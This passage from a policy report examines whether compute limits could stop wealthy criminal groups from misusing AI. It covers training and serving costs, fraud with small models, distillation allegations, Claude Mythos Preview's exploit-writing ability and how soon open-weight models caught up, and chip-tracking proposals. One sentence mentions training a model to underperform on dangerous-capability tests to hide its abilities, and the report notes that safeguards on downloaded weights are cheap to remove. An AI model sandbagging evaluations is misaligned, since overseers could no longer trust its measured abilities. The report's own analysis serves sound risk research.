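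Fine-tuning takes far less compute. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to build better interactive web pages. This took about 27 chip-hours on eight B200s, plus the fees for a hosted OpenAI model that graded the pages. Running the grading model on the researchers' own chips as well raised the total to about 192 chip-hours, or one day on the same server.

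Running a finished model takes the least hardware. In July 2026 the chipmaker AMD (2026) loaded Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model the same size as K3.1 Pro, onto one server with eight of its MI355X chips. The weights filled about two-thirds of each chip's memory. AMD checked the model on 1,319 school maths problems but published no speeds, so it is unclear how many people one server could serve. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, tells customers that Kimi K3 needs several linked servers, although AMD ran it on one.

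The table converts every chip into H100 equivalents by its TPP and uses a price of $5.60 per H100-hour. Real rental prices for newer chips differ, but the proportions matter more than the exact sums.

| Job | Hardware | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train Beam | 6,144 GB300s, then about 10,500 | 39 million | $220 million |
| Train A.X K2 (planned budget) | 512 B200s for 70 days | 2 million | $11 million |
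| Train the largest K2-Horizon model, before post-training | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation | 1.7 million | $9.5 million |
| Fine-tune that model on 330 billion tokens | 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation | 33,000 | $180,000 |
| Fine-tune the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model | 8 B200s | 60 to 440 | $340 to $2,500 |
| Run Kimi K3 for a day | 8 MI355Xs | 490 | $2,700 |

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $39 million, enough to keep 39 servers running Kimi K3 for a year. A group that spent that money on training would probably end up with a worse model than the one it could have downloaded, and would still have to pay to run it.

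Compute rules barely constrain jobs of this size. Eight MI355Xs have a combined TPP of about 323,000, less than 3% of the 12 million at which BIS's remote-access rule applies. The thresholds in the EU, California and New York are based on the compute used to train a model, not to run it. K2-Horizon's developers fine-tuned it with about 2% of the compute used for its original training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an outsider would have to use a third to become the model's provider. An exporter would still need a licence to deliver the server to Thailand or Cambodia. The server would draw less than 20 kilowatts, compared with 4 megawatts for a cluster that could do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a utility company would have no reason to notice it.

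Some open releases also record their developers' experience. *K2-Horizon* comes with the training data, code, logs and 380 saved copies of the models from different stages of training. Its developers describe what went wrong, including 40 occasions when they had to return the largest model to an earlier saved copy because its errors had suddenly jumped. Such a release puts into writing some practical knowledge of the kind Aum Shinrikyo's scientists were short of, though reading about a failure on thousands of chips is not the same as having fixed one.

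### Small models on ordinary hardware

A server with eight of the latest chips costs several hundred thousand dollars. A rich group can afford one but might not want to explain the purchase, and many purposes don't require one. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) argues that safety policy concentrates on large models while smaller ones become dangerous. He defines a low-compute model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

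Puri took more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard, averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best score on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% was a middling standard rather than the frontier. Puri warns that developers may tune models to do well on such tests without making them more useful.

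He then estimated how much compute an attacker would need to run four kinds of campaign with small models: disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He took the size of each campaign from a historical case, broke the campaign into pieces of text, images and sound, and measured the compute for each piece on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017. Because real campaigns vary, he repeated the calculation many times with different assumptions about details such as message length and image sharpness.

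A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip would have been enough for most of the estimates, and neither chip was under export control. Ten V100s would have covered even the highest estimates. Puri says someone could buy them on eBay for thousands of dollars, which would be less than the scammers in a fraud campaign spend on phones.

Puri measured whether cheap chips could produce the material fast enough, but he relies on other people's experiments to show that the material would work. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters persuaded people on political questions better than a human control group did. In another, people identified deepfake faces only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. In a third, phishing emails from Claude 3.5 were as persuasive as those of human experts. Claude 3.5 is a hosted model, but Puri argues that small open models have since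 overtaken it in a public ranking of chatbots. He accepts that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns, but expects that they will soon be able to if they can't already.

Newer models support his expectation about size. The K2-Horizon family includes a 7-billion-parameter model whose 18-gigabyte file a good home computer can hold. That model beats most open models of similar size on most of its developers' tests. Another model in the family, with fewer than 5 billion parameters active at a time, scores within a few points of one with 32 billion.

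Lowering the compute thresholds enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also restrict legitimate work. Puri measured the compute used by five ordinary jobs, such as transcribing calls for a customer-service centre, predicting protein shapes and training a system that recommends products. Every one needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. A single biomedical experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

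### Do compute limits cap the scale of an attack?

Puri accepts that compute rules can limit the size of attacks that get worse in proportion to the compute behind them, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance. For other attacks, he argues that scale and impact are only loosely connected. He cites a campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts around the Brexit referendum, which he says people think influenced a major political event. This example is weak because counting the posts is much easier than showing that they changed any votes. His example of a deadly pathogen is stronger, because a small amount of compute could contribute to enormous harm.

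For a rich group, the objection fails for the simpler reason that the limits in force start well above what most criminal projects would use. Under the remote-access rule, a provider could rent 37 servers like AMD's to a company from a restricted country before needing a licence, and a group from anywhere else would face no limit. A scam business might benefit from more than 37, since each victim of a pig-butchering scam takes weeks of conversation and extra servers could handle more conversations. But the main limit on such a business would be money, which the Prince Group had plenty of if the allegations against it are true.

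He also disputes the argument that current rules are adequate, because every model he studied is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and runs on chips that exporters can sell freely. Others argue that companies will protect themselves because fraud costs them money, but he cites surveys finding that many lack the staff or budget to do so. He discusses other remedies, including testing models for dangerous abilities, using AI for defence and teaching people to recognise fakes, but expects all of them to be difficult. For example, a developer who wanted to hide a model's abilities could train it to do badly on the tests.

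### Models that do one thing

Some specialised models are cheap enough for a group to train itself. *STORM* (2026), which presents a small model for predicting how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, compares the cost of larger tools for similar work. One of them, OpenFold3-preview 2, predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Training it took 14 days on 256 H100s, which is 86,016 chip-hours, or about $480,000. At 40% utilisation, the training used about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the reporting threshold for biological models in the 2023 executive order.

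*STORM* also gives a rough estimate for Boltz-2, a related model, by assuming that compute is proportional to the number of example structures, which was 5 million for Boltz-2 and 13 million for OpenFold3-preview 2. The estimate is about 33,000 H100-hours and $185,000, less than half the old threshold. Two similar models would therefore have fallen on opposite sides of that threshold, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they are.

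The cost may keep falling. Kembery cites a CNAS estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability drops about a thousandfold in five years. If biological models followed the same path, which nobody has established, the $480,000 run would cost about $480 in 2031.

Low cost alone does not make these models dangerous, however. Chemists and biologists use them to look for medicines, and someone who has a predicted structure still has to make the agent and keep it alive, which is where Aum's biologists failed. Puri similarly argues that a group that got the design of a virus from a language model would still need a laboratory.

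Tencent's risk assessment of its own Hy4 model gives some idea of how much general models help people cause harm. When it announced Hy4 in November 2026, Tencent reported a score of 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biology experiments, well below the leading models, and found no sign that Hy4 made biological harm significantly easier (CafeF). It had also removed material that teaches hacking from the training data, and its security laboratories found no notable risk of cyberattacks. Tencent promised to publish Hy4's weights later. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, so the assessment holds only for the version Tencent tested.

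### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

A developer can also use a model that it cannot download to improve its own. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or works through tasks, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries the Reuters report, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. In one of those papers, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's open models.

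On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies listed which American models each had used, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). They allege, for example, that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models for its Kimi series from mid-2025, and that Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. If the allegation against Moonshot is true, a group that downloads a Kimi model gets some of the abilities of American models that it could not have downloaded.

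The companies allegedly got around American restrictions with fraudulent accounts and a grey market of resellers. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reports that Anthropic had separately accused three Chinese laboratories of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which helps explain how the traffic could pass for ordinary use.

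The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. They also dispute the best-known figure for cheap AI, the $5.6 million DeepSeek reportedly spent training a model, because it leaves out the cost of the data. They are more cautious about the Chinese government's role, concluding only that it was "likely" aware.

China rejects the accusations. A spokesperson for its Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese firms for it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). China's embassy in Washington called the allegations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Distillation is not itself illegal. OpenAI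 and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but whether breaching those terms amounts to theft of intellectual property is disputed. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that they were open to acting in cases of theft, but made no firm commitment.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Outsiders can't settle this, because nobody has trained the same models without the borrowed answers. But both accounts leave a large role for compute. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science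 adviser, wrote in April that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals. Reuters also found that distillation doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. The six companies have large computing budgets, so their success is poor evidence of what a sect could do with a few servers and a subscription.

A private group would more likely distil on the scale of the Shanghai researchers, to teach an existing open model one skill. A provider might detect 16 million exchanges, but 5,000 would look like a few weeks of ordinary use by one customer. The group would still need a hosted model that didn't refuse its requests, which is a real obstacle when the skill is obviously criminal.

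### What criminals and armed groups do in practice

Public evidence about non-state groups consists mostly of fraud figures, and most of those are old. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in US losses in 2023 from business email scams, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. Puri writes that the FBI named generative AI as a key driver, but the total includes all such scams, whether or not the criminals used AI. The FBI has also warned that AI is contributing to a wave of sexual extortion.

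Security companies give more dramatic numbers. SlashNext reported that phishing rose by 1,265% in the year after October 2022, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. McAfee found that a quarter of the adults it surveyed had encountered an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Both companies sell protection against these threats, and the timing of the rise in phishing doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it.

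Investigators rarely learn which model a criminal used, because a fake voice or email usually doesn't show which model made it. One exception is DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures of women. Its makers built it on a small image model that runs on ordinary hardware, and copies of the app still circulate.

The armed groups in Berger's examples also rely on existing AI tools. None of these sources describes a criminal or armed group training its own large model. This is unsurprising if downloading and renting are as cheap as they seem, though a group that did train one would have good reason to keep it secret.

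Theft is another way to obtain a trained model. According to WHDH, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in September 2026 that hackers with a range of motives were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code. They also want cloud computing quotas, which they can use through hijacked accounts.

### Hosted and downloaded models

Whether anyone can stop a group from using a model depends largely on where it runs. A hosted model stays on the provider's machines and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can read the traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. OpenAI has closed accounts that hackers used for cyberattacks, though the accounts Puri mentions belonged to hackers with links to governments.

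Closing an account is only a partial remedy. The September advisory describes operators who switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and resellers who removed the details that would identify a user. The agencies suggest that companies secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an honest customer with bad answers and no way of knowing. The same measure could work against a fraud ring if the provider could recognise one, but a request for a polite sales message looks much the same whatever the sender plans to do with it.

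Some companies also host open-weight models for customers. According to Thunder Compute, Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens through Moonshot's own service or a reseller. A private server would cost $2,700 a day, enough to buy about 180 million output tokens from a host, which is probably far more than a small group would need. Hosting is therefore cheaper for light use, but the host gets the customer's payment details and questions. A group that wants privacy has to pay for its own server, a small expense for a rich group. If a host closes the group's account, the group can move to another host or download the same model, which it could not do with a closed model.

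Once a group has downloaded a model, the developer has no control over it. Moonshot cannot withdraw downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, see what users ask them or make users install a correction. Its licence does require very large operators to make a separate agreement with the company. CafeF reports that one source puts the threshold at $20 million in annual revenue. The Prince Group would have passed that in less than a day at its alleged peak, but a group that ignores fraud laws is unlikely to comply with a software licence.

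Puri points out that closing hosted accounts gives criminals another reason to move to models that run offline. For physical attacks, he suggests that officials identify and protect the raw materials and datasets an attacker would need. Materials can be harder to get than a model, which can be copied for free. Aum's biological programme, for example, apparently never obtained a dangerous strain.

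## How long a capability stays restricted: Claude Mythos Preview

A private group can download a model with a dangerous ability only after some developer has published one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than its predecessors at breaking into computers, and offered it only to organisations it had chosen. Independent testers have since measured how close other developers' models have come, so this case shows unusually clearly how long the wait for a downloadable model can last.

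### What the model could do

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train specially for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own testers, attributes its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

Hacking with a model requires finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something harmful, such as taking control of the machine. Earlier models were fairly good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the testers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview,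 it did so 181 times.

Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. A thousand runs on that system cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is worrying because some private groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo, have had plenty of money but been short of expertise.

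The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, checked the hacking skills independently. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could do a year earlier. It was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated company had no staff defending it, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies, but left open whether it could attack better-defended ones.

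Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated its lead. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which the security company AISLE showed eight other models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. All eight spotted it, including an open-weight model small enough to run on a home computer. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had worked from whole programs. The other models' results were also much less consistent on the OpenBSD flaw, which one of them classified as harmless. The test is good evidence that the ability to recognise a flaw had already spread by April, but it provides little evidence about the ability to write exploits.

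### Who received access

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but feared that attackers could gain first if developers released such models carelessly. Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so that they could find and repair flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June.

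Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent security researchers did not get access either. Criminal enterprises were shut out without anyone having to detect them, because Anthropic gave access only to about 200 organisations it trusted. A chip seller or cloud company has the harder job of noticing one bad customer among thousands of good ones.

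### How soon others caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within about three weeks. On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. In May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* raised GPT-5.5's figure to three of ten, the same as Mythos Preview's first result. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had reached six of ten.

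Other models took longer to match its exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and measures how far it gets towards taking control. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview took full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to take full control did so with two flaws, using a special set-up.

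The table combines results from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so GPT-5.5 would have given a member of the public less help than it gave them.

| Model | Announced | Who could use it | Average steps in The Last Ones (of 32) | Complete attacks | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
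| Claude Mythos Preview (first version) | April 2026 | Chosen organisations | 22 | 3 of 10 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The public, with safeguards | – | 3 of 10 | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Anyone, by download | 11 | None | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Anyone, by download | 17 | 1 of 10 | 32% |

Kimi K3 is the Moonshot model that AMD ran on a single server. Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic's announcement. Anyone with such a server could then run a model that occasionally finished the same simulated attack. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never took full control on ExploitBench, while the best American models did so with about 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

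Open-weight models have improved since. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and it was openly available by late October. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). The testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek open-weight model with a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers can use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the OpenAI model met about 81% of the goals and DeepSeek's 73%. Each attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. The gap in goals met was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where OpenAI's model met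 27 of 31 and DeepSeek's met 21.

Open models did best in a test by the Israeli firm A Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that a small DeepSeek model found 93% of the flaws that testers had planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models. None of the five was a Claude model, though, and planted flaws in small applications are probably easier to find than flaws in a mature browser.

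These results suggest that open-weight models have caught up on some hacking tasks in about eight months, but none of the results shows an open model writing exploits as well as Mythos Preview did in April. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models that capable to be widely available within six to twelve months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027.

The best closed models have meanwhile improved. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run, although its designers had not planted a route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by the newer model took 15 hours and cost $168. The network still had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better start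 than AISI intended.

### Open models and home computers in general

Testers usually measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding a closed model with about the same score and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking skill at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it matched only one released seven months earlier. AISI warned that these lags did not predict how soon open models would make the same sudden jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

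Epoch AI gets similar figures. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months in general ability since January, slightly more than Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so by that estimate it matches closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

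A model a few months behind the best can be much less capable. In February, AISI estimated that the hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete were doubling in length every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could reliably complete tasks only about 35% to 55% as long.

The lag is longer for a model that runs on one consumer chip. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a top gaming chip could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models may do better on standard tests than in real use. If the same lag held for hacking, a home computer would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. That seems too early, because the open models that came closest on ExploitBench still fell well short, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a gaming chip. Toner's "couple of years" looks more realistic.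 But a rich group need not wait for a home version, since it can pay for a server as soon as somebody publishes suitable weights.

### What defenders did with the time

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments and companies know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests helping operators of power grids and similar services improve their security, paying for new defensive tools, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She thinks the buffer can be lengthened by delaying wide release a little, as Anthropic did, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

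*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort these preparations, based on a five-step chain of harm: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Limits on training or release act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, after the capability has spread. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage.

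For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean better detection of intruders and agreements between countries to prosecute them. Defence could mean using AI to find weaknesses, and remedy could mean spare equipment and plans for quick repairs. Bernardi and colleagues used these examples to illustrate their framework and did not test whether they work. In terms of that framework, Glasswing delayed the spread of the capability and ran a large programme of defence. It did little for avoidance or remedy, which depend more on police forces, governments and the owners of the grid.

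The best evidence on the defence comes from Mosk, who compared public records of software flaws at 13 large American firms in Glasswing with those at Chinese technology firms that could not join. Disclosures by the Glasswing firms more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, a gain of about 36 per firm per month, and the Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and a summary of the study reproduced by Mediafax puts the gain at only about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large firms outside China.

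Mosk also found that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Much of this drop comes from the firms disclosing more flaws. For example, if a firm used to disclose 1,000 flaws and now discloses 2,200, a fall in the share exploited from 1.4% to 0.5% reduces the number exploited only from 14 to 11. Mosk found no change in the number exploited when comparing the Glasswing firms with large firms outside China. The result shows that publishing many more flaws did not lead attackers to exploit more of them, which was a real risk.

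Public records reveal less about unfixed flaws, because companies often wait for a fix before publishing details. On the day Glasswing began, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found, because checking and reporting each one takes time. Within a month, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and had not yet disclosed most of them, according to company figures that Mosk cites. Neither figure shows how many of those flaws have been fixed since.

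Mosk's finding that firms kept up with repairs covers only 13 very large organisations. Apple and Microsoft have paid security teams that repair their own products, whereas volunteers maintain much open-source software and may suddenly face dozens of reports. A repair also protects only the people who install it, and Mosk could not observe whether they did.

Help Net Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The advice is sensible, but it suggests that many organisations were still preparing for April's models when better ones arrived. A private group doesn't need the newest model to attack a hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates.

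### Compute, company choice and government rules

Three things could have caused the delay: the cost of compute, Anthropic's decision and government rules.

The cost of using such a model was hardly a barrier for a rich group, which could easily afford what Anthropic spent on searching OpenBSD. Compute matters more for training. The Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models have far fewer chips than their American rivals, partly because of export controls. This shortage probably delayed a downloadable equivalent, though nobody has separated its effect from those of engineering, data and distillation. If compute controls held back private groups here, they did so indirectly, by slowing the large companies whose models such groups could later download.

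The immediate cause of the delay was Anthropic's decision not to publish the weights of Mythos Preview on 7 April. The delay ends when any developer able to match the model decides to publish, so its length depends on the least cautious of them. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprint of a *Wired* article. Moonshot planned to wait only eleven days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights.

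A company can also change its mind. VPNCentral's *Anthropic prepares broader Claude Mythos release after Project Glasswing security push* cites a Reuters report of 28 May that Anthropic was working to release Mythos to all its customers within weeks. Anthropic would still host the model, so it would keep some control. An open-weight developer must rely on safeguards built into the model, which are often weak. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

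Government rules contributed least to the original restriction. Mosk describes it as "private rather than governmental", although it divided countries much as an export control would. The training-compute laws in the EU, California and New York may require a developer to assess and report the risks of such a model, but passing the compute threshold does not by itself require the developer to keep the weights private. The delay that restrained private groups in 2026 therefore depended largely on a few companies choosing to be cautious.

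### Whether tighter compute limits would lengthen the delay

Other developers catch up partly by buying more compute and partly by finding methods that need less. Governments might slow the search for such methods by limiting researchers' compute, which would keep dangerous abilities expensive for longer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested how strict the limits would have to be.

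Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP used in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware, then counted how many fell below various limits. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s per developer.

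Many important ideas took very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight older Nvidia chips. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in about 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations used negligible total compute because they only made existing calculations run faster, although testing some of them required a lot of hardware.

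The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so a real cap might have blocked more ideas than he found. But researchers with little compute learn to use it carefully, which would make a cap less effective. Barnett also left out improvements in reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of the chip time for some models.

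Research is also using more compute. The amount used to develop these innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that used a negligible amount. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. Such a cap would still be far stricter than any rule in force. Even the BIS limit on renting to companies from restricted countries allows up to 757 H100s at each foreign data centre, and researchers elsewhere face no limit.

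Barnett thinks some loss of speed is probably worth accepting for safety, but concludes that caps would have to work alongside other measures, such as legal ones. An eight-chip limit would affect university laboratories and small companies, which Sastry and colleagues advise governments not to restrict. It also could not withdraw published methods, which private groups can read for free.

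## Proposals to track small clusters and individual chips

Current compute rules apply only to amounts of compute well above what a private group is likely to need. A data centre abroad can rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, and the EU presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP. Some researchers want governments to track clusters of fewer than twenty chips, or every advanced chip.

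### Treating chips like enriched uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. They think great powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them a decisive advantage. They consider terrorists less predictable, so they want governments to limit what terrorists can do. Unlike most compute rules, their chip proposal mainly targets non-state groups.

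Anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they told the authorities about every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the declared list, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Officials would also check that owners had destroyed the chips they wrote off, rather than secretly reselling them.

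New firmware (the basic software built into a device) could make a chip report its location, shut down in the wrong country, require regular licence renewal or connect only to approved chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not eliminate them.

Their argument that all this would hold terrorists back relies on a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute produces a better model, but it does not show that a particular dangerous ability will always need the same amount, and the access effect means that it will need less each year. They also say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. That is plausible for the largest sites, but 16 H100s draw only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as fifteen American homes.

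### A limit of sixteen chips

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop such AI from being built. They expect the halt to reduce misuse by terrorists too, though that is not its main purpose.

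The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, according to Rahman. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, a limit about one six-thousandth of the cluster size in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections and informants. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips to check whether owners were running existing models or training new ones.

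The ban would have stopped the largest K2-Horizon model, which took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It would also cover most training runs that a rich private group might try. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $3.9 million at $5.60 per chip-hour, and one of 10^22 FLOP costs about $39,000.

The remaining gap is what a group could do with 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they perform 16 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15, operations a second, which is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP over a year.

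| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Start of monitoring under the agreement | 10^22 | 18 days |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 4 months |
| OpenFold3-preview 2 (protein structures) | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.4 years |
| Ban under the agreement | 10^24 | 5 years |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 50 years |

An unregistered cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold in less than three weeks. Within a year, it could train a specialised biological model that would have exceeded the reporting threshold in the 2023 order. It could not train a large general-purpose model in a reasonable time.

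Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Rahman assumes a lower price per chip but estimates that servers and networking double the cost, bringing a complete cluster to about $800,000. At its alleged peak, the Prince Group's income would have covered $800,000 in under 40 minutes.

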